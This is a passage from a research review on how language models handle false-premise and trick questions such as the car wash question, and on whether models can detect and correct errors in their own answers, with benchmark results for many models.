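BullshitBench contains no sound questions, so it cannot measure false alarms. Its questions are also odder than the mistaken ones that real users ask. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, half of them with a false premise. The models answered both kinds equally fluently. The researchers also asked the models whether each question's premise was sound, and scored how well the replies separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67. The fifth scored 0.43 because it called nearly every question sound.

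These results suggest that asking a model to check plausibility is less useful for questions than for plain statements, at least for small models. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the better models, scored sound questions 0.93 on average and faulty ones 0.84, so any threshold that caught many faulty questions would also reject many sound ones. Measurements of the models' internal activations separated sound questions from faulty ones better than anything the models wrote, much as Lepori and colleagues' vectors had for possible and impossible events.

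A model can also be a bad judge even if it almost never refuses a sound question. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a model that runs on the user's device. It refused only 0.7% of 150 sound questions, but made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as ones about the properties of things that do not exist. A comparable Gemma model made up answers 43 percentage points less often. Adding an unreliable check does not solve the problem, since *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak checking of presuppositions makes models worse at answering questions in general.

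### A premise that the model can use

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, proposes that models answer a faulty question when the faulty part gives them something they can use to produce an answer, and object when it doesn't.

The experiment, from October 2026, starts with school arithmetic problems. Each question gets an extra premise that the problem does not support. Madiraju varied two things:

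1. **Usability.** A usable premise supplies a number for the calculation, such as a price of $3 for each item. An inert premise supplies nothing useful, such as a birthplace in Ohio.
2. **Person.** The premise concerns either somebody in the problem or somebody who does not appear in it.

This gives four combinations, with 150 questions in each. In one example, a problem gives Jones 14 items but includes no information about money. The question asks for the total in dollars. When the premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that there was no financial information and the total could not be determined. When the premise was that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the price was new.

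The table gives the results for premises about a person in the problem. "Flagged" means the response said the question was unanswerable, and "answered" means it gave an answer anyway. Some responses did both and some did neither.

| Model | Flagged, inert premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, inert premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
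| Qwen2.5 3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Flagging fell by 8 to 30 percentage points when the premise was usable, across all four models and both kinds of person. The gap was smaller in the larger model of each family, but it remained.

Madiraju is cautious about what this proves. Nobody told the models to reject premises that appeared only in the question, and the premises were unsupported but not false. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that going along with what a speaker states is ordinary cooperation. A pupil whose teacher added "suppose he sells them for $3" would also answer $42. Some of the difference in how the models treat usable and inert premises is correct behaviour, because only a usable premise makes the question answerable if the model accepts it.

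Cooperation doesn't fully explain why models accept nonsensical questions. In a version with questions about short texts, models sometimes falsely wrote that the passage stated the invented premise. In another experiment, Madiraju either deleted an intermediate number from the smallest Gemma model's working or replaced it with a wrong one, which the model could have checked against the problem. When the change came late in the working, the model still reached the right answer 98% of the time after a deletion, but only 35% after a replacement.

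Models behaved differently when they graded somebody else's solution. The largest model rejected 29% of solutions with an invented fact, 5% of those with a missing step and 2% of intact ones. Madiraju had expected models to be more lenient towards an invented fact than towards a missing step. The low rejection rate for missing steps may be harmless, because the judges had to decide only whether the answer followed, and a reader can often fill in a step.

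The results suggest another reason for the rock answer. Without a web page, a model asked how many rocks to eat has no number to give, and that may prompt it to object. ResFrac's page supplied one, "at least one small rock per day", which made the absurd question answerable, as the $3 price did for Jones.

Telling a model to examine each question first can make its responses worse, as it did in Madiraju's test. The prompt made the smallest Gemma model label every question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Its accuracy on sound questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, and standing instructions written by Kirichenko and colleagues did help larger models. Those instructions described when not to answer and let the model respond in its own way, whereas Madiraju's prompt required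 a label before the model had done any work on the problem.

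## Knowing a fact and failing to apply it

In the cases so far, the model was misled by something in its context, such as a satirical page, a false dose or an invented price. Models can also give absurd advice when nothing in the context is misleading. In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) lists the four as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All of them recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

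### The car wash question

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked the same question on behalf of Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many models. Asked once, 42 of the 53 models chose walking. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five chose driving every time, and 33 never did.

Most of the wrong answers recommended walking to save fuel and help the environment. Some recommended walking even though they mentioned taking the car to the wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that walking would let the user "easily transport your car to the wash", according to the raw results that Opper published.

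A right answer did not always show understanding either. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the first run, on the grounds that producing the food that fuels a walker pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the next ten runs, it gave the same reason but recommended walking each time.

The question is also harder for people than it looks. Of 10,000 people who answered it using two buttons, one for walking and one for driving, 71.5% chose driving. Some probably answered in a hurry, and offering both options suggests that either would work.

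The models that failed almost certainly had the necessary fact. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with no other instructions, and it chose walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. This follow-up nearly states the answer, but the model could not have used it to correct itself without knowing that a car has to be at the car wash.

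### How distance sets the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, leaned towards each answer. They did not let the models write anything. They added a marker for the final answer after the question and read off the probability of each word at that point:

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

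A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and each point above 0 multiplies the odds in favour of walking by about 2.7. For a car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave walking a higher probability than driving in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (nearly a million to 1). The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, averaged −2.4, which is odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of driving.

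The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to buy coffee. Distance is a good reason to walk or drive to a coffee shop, but it should not matter at all for the car wash. If the need to bring the car settled the question, the car wash score would stay below 0 at every distance. If that need were only one influence among others, the score would fall with distance just as it does for coffee, but from a lower starting point:

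score for the car wash ≈ score for coffee + a constant shift

All seven models followed the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it preferred driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 1 km |
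| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B still preferred walking when the car wash was a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B got the answer right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to make it choose driving. Its success was also fragile, since it chose driving in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, where models had to give a reason with their choice.

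The shift could mean that the models gave some weight to the need to bring the car. But they may simply have responded to the word "car", which is associated with "drive" and appears in the car wash questions but not the coffee questions. Related words like these also misled the base models that Michaelov and colleagues tested.

Another experiment casts more doubt on how much the models considered the purpose of the trip. Li and colleagues replaced the distance with a blank, the vague "not far from my home", or 100 kilometres. Each change moved every model towards driving. They then replaced the purpose in similar ways, including with buying a coffee. A model that had been taking the car into account should have moved towards walking, but the effects were mostly smaller and went in both directions. The researchers treat this comparison as a rough guide because the size of the effects depended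 heavily on the replacement.

### Does a prominent detail explain the mistake?

These results suggest that a prominent detail, the short distance, outweighs an unstated condition. If so, models should make fewer mistakes when the detail is less prominent. Li and colleagues found this in a broader test of 14 models on everyday choices. They wrote 19 scenarios, each in three versions, in which the misleading detail was strong, medium or weak. For instance, the car wash was 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or about two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the detail became weaker.

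A theory about prominent details does not by itself explain why models in the same test missed one kind of unstated condition much more often than others. They chose correctly only 62% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. For four other kinds of condition, such as a shop that does not offer the service or a load that is too heavy to carry, they were right 82% to 93% of the time.

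*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake salience bias. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, consists of 1,145 requests for help with impossible tasks, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, or preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. The problem is obscured by numbers that suggest a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not go along with the plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30%. Pass rates were lower on questions with more irrelevant numbers, as the theory predicts, but these were different questions and may have differed in other ways too.

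The low scores say little about how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers selected and rewrote the questions to make a strong model fail. The types of failure are more informative. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, recognised the problem and complied anyway in 44% of its answers, compared with 27% in which it recognised the problem and refused. (The paper's headline figure for this model, 86%, is higher because the calculation leaves out the refusals.)

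Wu and colleagues argue that models have the knowledge but the wording of the task suppresses it. To test this, they took answers in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact on its own. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. This is weaker support than it seems, because a model that has just mentioned a problem already has the relevant knowledge. The test did not cover answers that never questioned the task, which made up 29% to 60% of each model's total. Some of those may have come from not knowing the fact.

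*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 short questions in 20 categories, each built around a particular kind of trap. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, got 80.3% right, while GPT-4o got 39.7%. One of the two hardest categories contains questions like the car wash question, such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairs. The models averaged 40% on these. They averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, perhaps because such questions are common in textbooks and puzzle books.

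Tang also concludes that models follow a habit that is usually right, such as walking to nearby places, and fail to bring up what they know about the exception. But the models did just as badly on questions about what someone can see from a given position. Those questions seem to depend more on picturing a scene than on ignoring a misleading detail, so one explanation may not fit all the failures.

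Extended reasoning added only about three percentage points overall. It raised GPT-5.4's score on social situations by 27 points and lowered its score on simple physics by the same amount. Each category has only five questions, so a few changed answers could produce swings this large.

### Caution that passes for understanding

A model could also get the car wash question right by always recommending driving. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two, with an unstated condition that applies in only one version. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged every version, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the change reversed the majority's choice.

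For each model they calculated

selectivity = P(apply the condition when it holds) − P(apply it when it does not)

A model gets 0 if it always or never makes the cautious choice. The table shows some of the ten models and, for comparison, the people who checked the questions.

| | Applied the condition when it held | Applied it when it did not | Selectivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
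| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 |
| People | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first if the test contained only questions with a condition, but it ranks fourth when false alarms count. All ten models raised a false alarm more often than they missed a condition. But GPT-5.4 made the right choice on only 47% of the questions where an object had to be at the destination, so the false alarms do not mean that the models had become too cautious about cars.

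### One method, two prompts

Jo looked for instructions that would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the car wash question correctly. One prompt gave the model the role of an expert adviser and told it to use the STAR interview method, which meant describing the situation, task, action and result in that order. Another prompt kept the role but replaced STAR with facts about the user, including that her Honda Civic was in the driveway at home. Jo ran each prompt 20 times.

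| Instructions | Chose driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Role only | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and facts | 95% |
| All of these and details of the user's situation | 100% |

The facts helped much less than the method, even though the method added no information about the car. Jo attributes the difference to the step where the model writes down the task. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful STAR answers, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Once a model has written that the car must get to the car wash, that sentence is part of its context and affects everything it writes afterwards.

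A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test whether the method would still work inside a real product. With the short STAR prompt, the model chose driving in all 20 trials, and then in all of another 100. Jo also placed the same four steps inside the prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program that Jo develops. That prompt was more than 60 lines long, told the model to answer as a job candidate, and included rules such as "Lead with specifics". The model never chose driving with one candidate's profile and chose it 30% of the time with another.

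In a separate trial with the InterviewMate prompt, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, found that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo concludes that the longer prompt led the model to answer before doing the reasoning that the answer should have come from.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the two prompts differed in length, role, content and style as well as in the order they encouraged. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so the short prompt may not fully explain the perfect score. Both studies used a single question to which the answer was always driving, so a prompt could have raised the score just by making the model more likely to recommend driving.

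Li and colleagues' pairs guard against that last problem, and their results for prompts are much less encouraging. They asked four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for success, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt clearly improved selectivity, by four percentage points. Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 more likely to apply conditions that did not hold. However, Wu and colleagues report large gains from telling two models to check first whether a task was feasible. Every task in their benchmark was impossible, so a model that had only become more likely to object to any task would have improved just as much.

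Stating the missing condition did help. When Li and colleagues added a clause saying, for example, that the couch was too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of the same length, such as one about the couch's fabric, made almost no difference. Jo's facts about the Honda may have had such a modest effect because they included where the car was, but not that it had to be at the car wash.

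A language model can have a fact stored and still not use it in an answer, because nothing in the question calls it up. The fact becomes much more useful if it is stated explicitly in the context before the model answers. For example, a model that answers correctly when asked whether people can digest stones may still not use that fact when summarising a page about geologists.

### A famous question and newer models

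The original question is a worse test now that it is well known. In a later version on Opper's site, Sonar Pro chose to take the car and explained, with citations, that this was the human reasoning "highlighted in the AI car wash test". A model that searches the web can find the answer and an account of how other models got it wrong. Newer models may also have learned it in training.

Despite this, some models still answer wrongly. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, a service that the company built after its February test, 36 of 49 models chose walking. One of them was GLM 5, which had chosen driving in eight of ten runs in February. In another poll, Opper asked only Claude Opus 4.8, which chose driving and explained that the dirty car would otherwise stay at home. That result is encouraging, but it is only one answer.

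Less famous questions of the same kind are better evidence. Li and colleagues tested models in July 2026 on 16 scenarios in which an object had to be at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time. Some of these models may have learned the general lesson from discussion of the car wash question, but applying it correctly to tyres and boats would still be an improvement.

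### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), whose authors are mostly at Google DeepMind, is a broader test that covers the newest models. It has 544 questions that are easy for people but that earlier models got wrong. They include counting the mugs without steam in a picture, following a simple rule about letters, and answering a well-known riddle with an important detail changed. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in each group differ slightly in their wording or pictures.

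Four people tried one question from each group without any tools, and the researchers kept a group only if at least three of them succeeded. The people were right 91% of the time on the remaining questions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 86%.

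| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% |

Repetition alone would cause some of the drop. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models do much better because their errors are concentrated in a few questions. Nobody gave people the same repeated test, so it is unclear how people would compare.

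Most of the remaining errors have little to do with plausibility. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning barely helped with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for getting all 16 right from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

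About 8% of the wrong answers resembled the car wash mistake more closely. The model overlooked the detail that mattered and either answered the familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. Kelly and colleagues used another language model to sort the errors, so these shares are approximate. Only 16 of the 544 questions directly test common sense about the physical world, which is too few to show that the newest models no longer make the car wash mistake.

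Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google brought to search in November 2026, had particular trouble with pictures. On questions about reasoning and language, it would get all 16 right 84% of the time, about as often as GPT-6.2 Sol, but on vision questions it would do so only 48% of the time. Its lower overall score is therefore a poor predictor of how well it would answer a written question about rocks.

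## Judging one's own answer

When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed, the model nearly always took back its advice to walk. But the question pointed straight at the mistake. Nobody asks such a question while a search engine is answering, so the model would have to find fault with its own answer. This is called self-evaluation, and it can happen in three set-ups:

- **While writing.** The answer is unfinished, and the model has to notice the error and change course by itself.
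- **In the same conversation.** The answer is finished, and someone asks the model to review it. The question, any retrieved pages and the answer are all still in the context.
- **In a fresh session.** The model gets the answer, and perhaps the question, without the rest of the conversation that produced it.

For the rock answer, the first two set-ups keep ResFrac's page in the context, where it still supports the advice, but the developer can leave the page out of a fresh session.

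Self-correction requires a model to detect an error and then replace the wrong answer with a right one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) presents a training method that separates these two tasks. Each step the model writes is an ordinary step, a step that reports an error in the previous one, or a repaired step. Detection alone could be enough for a search engine, because it can withhold a bad answer and show the usual links.

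### Early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether base models with up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its answer, labelled the "proposed answer", and asked whether that answer was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, school mathematics and programming.

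When the prompt included some worked examples, answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Without examples, P(True) usually stayed close to 50%. Showing the model several of its own attempts at the question also helped, more for short answers than for long ones. For example, before judging whether James Monroe was the third US president, the model would see the answers James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington.

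The models in this test had no explicit way to tell their own words from anyone else's. They were therefore checking claims on request, and those claims happened to be their own.

A year later, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) found that models wrote false statements that they could recognise as false in a new session. In one example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

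The researchers asked 500 questions about prime numbers, 500 about US senators and 500 about connecting flights. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working through the question. That first word stayed in the context, and the models made up reasons to fit it. In new sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false reasons as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers did not have the models check any true reasons, so these figures do not show how often the models would wrongly reject a true one.

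Asking the models to think step by step made them much more accurate. They answered all the senator questions correctly and got at most 10% of the prime number questions wrong. When GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer, its working nearly always contained a step that it could recognise as false when the step was presented separately.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested whether models understood what they had written. In one task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote an article to fit a summary and then had to pick the best summary of that article from several options. They often chose wrongly, even though the researchers used only texts that people had judged to be good. People did better on the same questions. In a related test with ordinary articles, GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the others were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. An obvious error,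 such as advice to eat rocks, is more like the unrelated summaries than the subtly wrong ones.

The most discouraging early result came from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Models answered a question, reviewed their answer in the same conversation, and then answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With help from the answer key |
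|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the reviews as soon as an answer was right, as some earlier studies had done. This kept right answers from being changed, but it also let random guessing raise the score. The common sense test has five options per question, so if GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, it would have reached about 88%.

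Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, partly because a request for a review can suggest that something is wrong. GPT-4 Turbo's score on common sense fell from 84.0% to 74.5% after one review when it was prompted to find the problems with a wrong answer, but only to 81.5% when it was prompted to verify the answer and explain. Huang and colleagues concluded that the basic difficulty was detecting wrong answers, which a model has to do before it can choose which ones to change.

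Taking the most common of nine separate answers raised GPT-3.5's mathematics score from 76.7% to 88.2%. A debate between copies of the model, using the same number of answers, raised it only to 83.0%.

### When a model disagrees with itself

Fresh-session tests can also measure how consistent a model is. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to write an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, or something that was not an example. In a separate query, they showed the model what it had written and asked whether it was an example. They then calculated

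incoherence = 2 × share of cases in which the verdict did not match the original request

The score is twice the share of cases in which a model contradicted itself. Perfect consistency scores 0, and random verdicts score 1 because they would be inconsistent half the time. The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, so models contradicted themselves in 1% to 32% of cases. GPT-4o (0.64) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.61) did worst. Two reasoning models, o3-mini (0.03) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.04), did best, although Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.09) came close.

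A model with a consistently wrong idea of slant rhyme would score 0, so a low score does not prove that a model understands the concept. Nor can one tell from a high score whether the example or the verdict was wrong.

In a second test, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, gave each a right or slightly wrong answer, and then graded the answer. The grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases, and o3-mini did no better than average. In one published case, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then rejected its own answer. A search engine that relied on this kind of check would have discarded a correct answer.

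### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, for example, the user asks what 1 + 1 makes and gives the wrong answer, 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the wrong answer appears at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it must have had the knowledge.

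Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply / share corrected in the user's message)

On very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply. Its blind-spot score was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997 = 0.572. A score of 0 would mean that it corrected errors at the same rate in both places.

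In the main experiment, Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted an error, and 448 harder problems with real errors from another model's solutions. The models' average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own reply | Own reply followed by "Wait" |
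|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning off corrected almost none. The problem also appeared outside mathematics, where four models had an average blind spot of 63% on logic puzzles and on tracking objects that people swap.

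The last column shows the effect of adding the word "Wait" after the error. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training or hint about what was wrong. "But" and "However" also worked, though not as well.

Tsui's explanation is that the examples used to teach models to answer people rarely show anyone correcting themselves. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" in several widely used collections of these examples. In the ordinary collections, the typical example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. People who write example answers generally write only a clean final version, so a model trained on them gets little practice at correcting an answer partway through.

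A training experiment supports this explanation. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. In school mathematics, the share of errors it corrected in its own reply rose from 2% to 36%. Part of the reduction came from correcting fewer errors in the user's message, where the share fell from 65% to 56%. Very few of the training examples were about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

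The location of the error also affects the model's activations. Tsui computed the average difference vector between activations for errors in the two places, much as Lepori and colleagues had done for possible and impossible events. Subtracting this vector while Llama 3.1 8B processed an error in its own reply raised the share of school mathematics errors it corrected from 2% to 26%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect.

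Part of the blind spot may come from the rules of conversation rather than reluctance to admit a mistake. A wrong claim in a user's message calls for a reply, whereas after writing a complete sentence such as "The answer is 3", the model would most naturally stop. Tsui acknowledges that the study's design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the claim from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

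Someone other than the model had also written nearly all of these errors. Tsui therefore took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, so in at least that share they had the knowledge to correct the error but had not used it. The test counted only right final answers, so the models may also have noticed errors they could not fix.

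### Noticing an error while writing

Every problem in Tsui's main test contains an error, so a model can only gain by doubting itself. In ordinary use, most of what a model writes is correct. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested four open models on mathematics and had them state their confidence after each step. The models made 2,017 errors on problems they could solve.

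The models' stated confidence barely changed when they made an error. It averaged between 95.1% and 99.9% at the first error, depending on the model. Its scores for distinguishing wrong steps from sound ones ranged from 0.500 to 0.561, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and fewer than 2% of the other models' errors.

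Theron also inserted expressions of doubt into the models' reasoning. This could lead a model to recover from a wrong step, but after a correct step it made the model abandon a sound approach, and the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 percentage points. Inserting "Wait" has the same limitation, because somebody still has to decide when to do it. The four models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 15 billion parameters, so the latest reasoning models may notice far more errors.

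*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and let the models continue. They openly fixed the error in 27% of cases, followed it to a wrong answer in 28%, and reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45%. A model's failure to mention an error is therefore weak evidence that the error misled it, and its written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer.

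A model may have internal information about an error that its stated judgement does not reflect. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper, cites evidence that internal signals of confidence influence whether models decline to answer, while the confidence they state does not guide that decision well. It also cites a finding that a model becomes more confident in an answer when it sees that it gave the same answer earlier, which is a reason to review answers outside the conversation that produced them.

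### Starting a fresh session

Reviewing an answer in a fresh session has a small measured benefit. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had a model review them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were justified.

| Type of review | F1 |
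|---|---|
| Fresh session | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Separate reviewer that receives the context | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh reviewer's advantage is statistically reliable only over a second review in the same session. An earlier version of the paper also reported a clear advantage over a single same-session review, but that result came from the first of several runs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds that the fresh reviewer did not see the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once.

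Repeating the review produced many more false complaints and found few additional errors. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), one fresh review found an average of 2.6 of the five errors in each piece and made 5.2 false complaints. Further rounds found at most 3.1 errors but made 8.5 to 9.7 false complaints. A reviewer that has already reported the obvious problems and has to report more tends to invent some.

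Some of models' apparent preference for their own work comes from labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had models score identical research proposals, labelled either as the judge's own work or as another model's. The label changed the scores, but the true author made no significant difference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether judges prefer their own work when it is unlabelled. In one experiment with 20 judges and pairs of equally good answers, eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's. Another experiment found that judges give higher scores to text to which they assign high probability, whoever wrote it.

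A fresh session can remove labels and a misleading page from the context, but the model judging the answer still has the same stored knowledge, and the same sentences are still familiar to it.

### What more computing adds

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, tested whether models judge their own work better with more computing. A model wrote up to 128 solutions to each problem and scored each one repeatedly, and the solution with the highest average score became its final answer. Because the extra computing went into repeating the judgements, the study is only indirect evidence about longer reasoning within a single judgement.

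The researchers considered every pair of one right and one wrong solution. Let p be the probability that the wrong solution scores at least as high as the right one. This error rate splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part, the squared bias, is large when the model consistently prefers the wrong solution. The second, the variance, is large when its preference keeps changing. If p is 0.5, both are 0.25, and averaging more judgements may produce the right answer. If p is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09. The model then makes the same mistake most of the time, and averaging would make it do so even more consistently.

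As the number of judgements grew, the variance kept falling, but the bias soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the remaining error. If the model had picked a right solution whenever it had written one, its final answers would have been right about 14 percentage points more often.

Judging several solutions together made the scores more accurate. One contest problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, and GPT-OSS-20B often assumed without justification that all three were greater than 1. The model gave one of these wrong solutions 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts when scoring it alone, but only 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 attempts when scoring it in random groups of four. In one group, a competing solution had a smaller answer, which led the model to examine the assumption and reject it. A majority vote would have failed because the wrong answer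 was more common than the right one among the 128 solutions.

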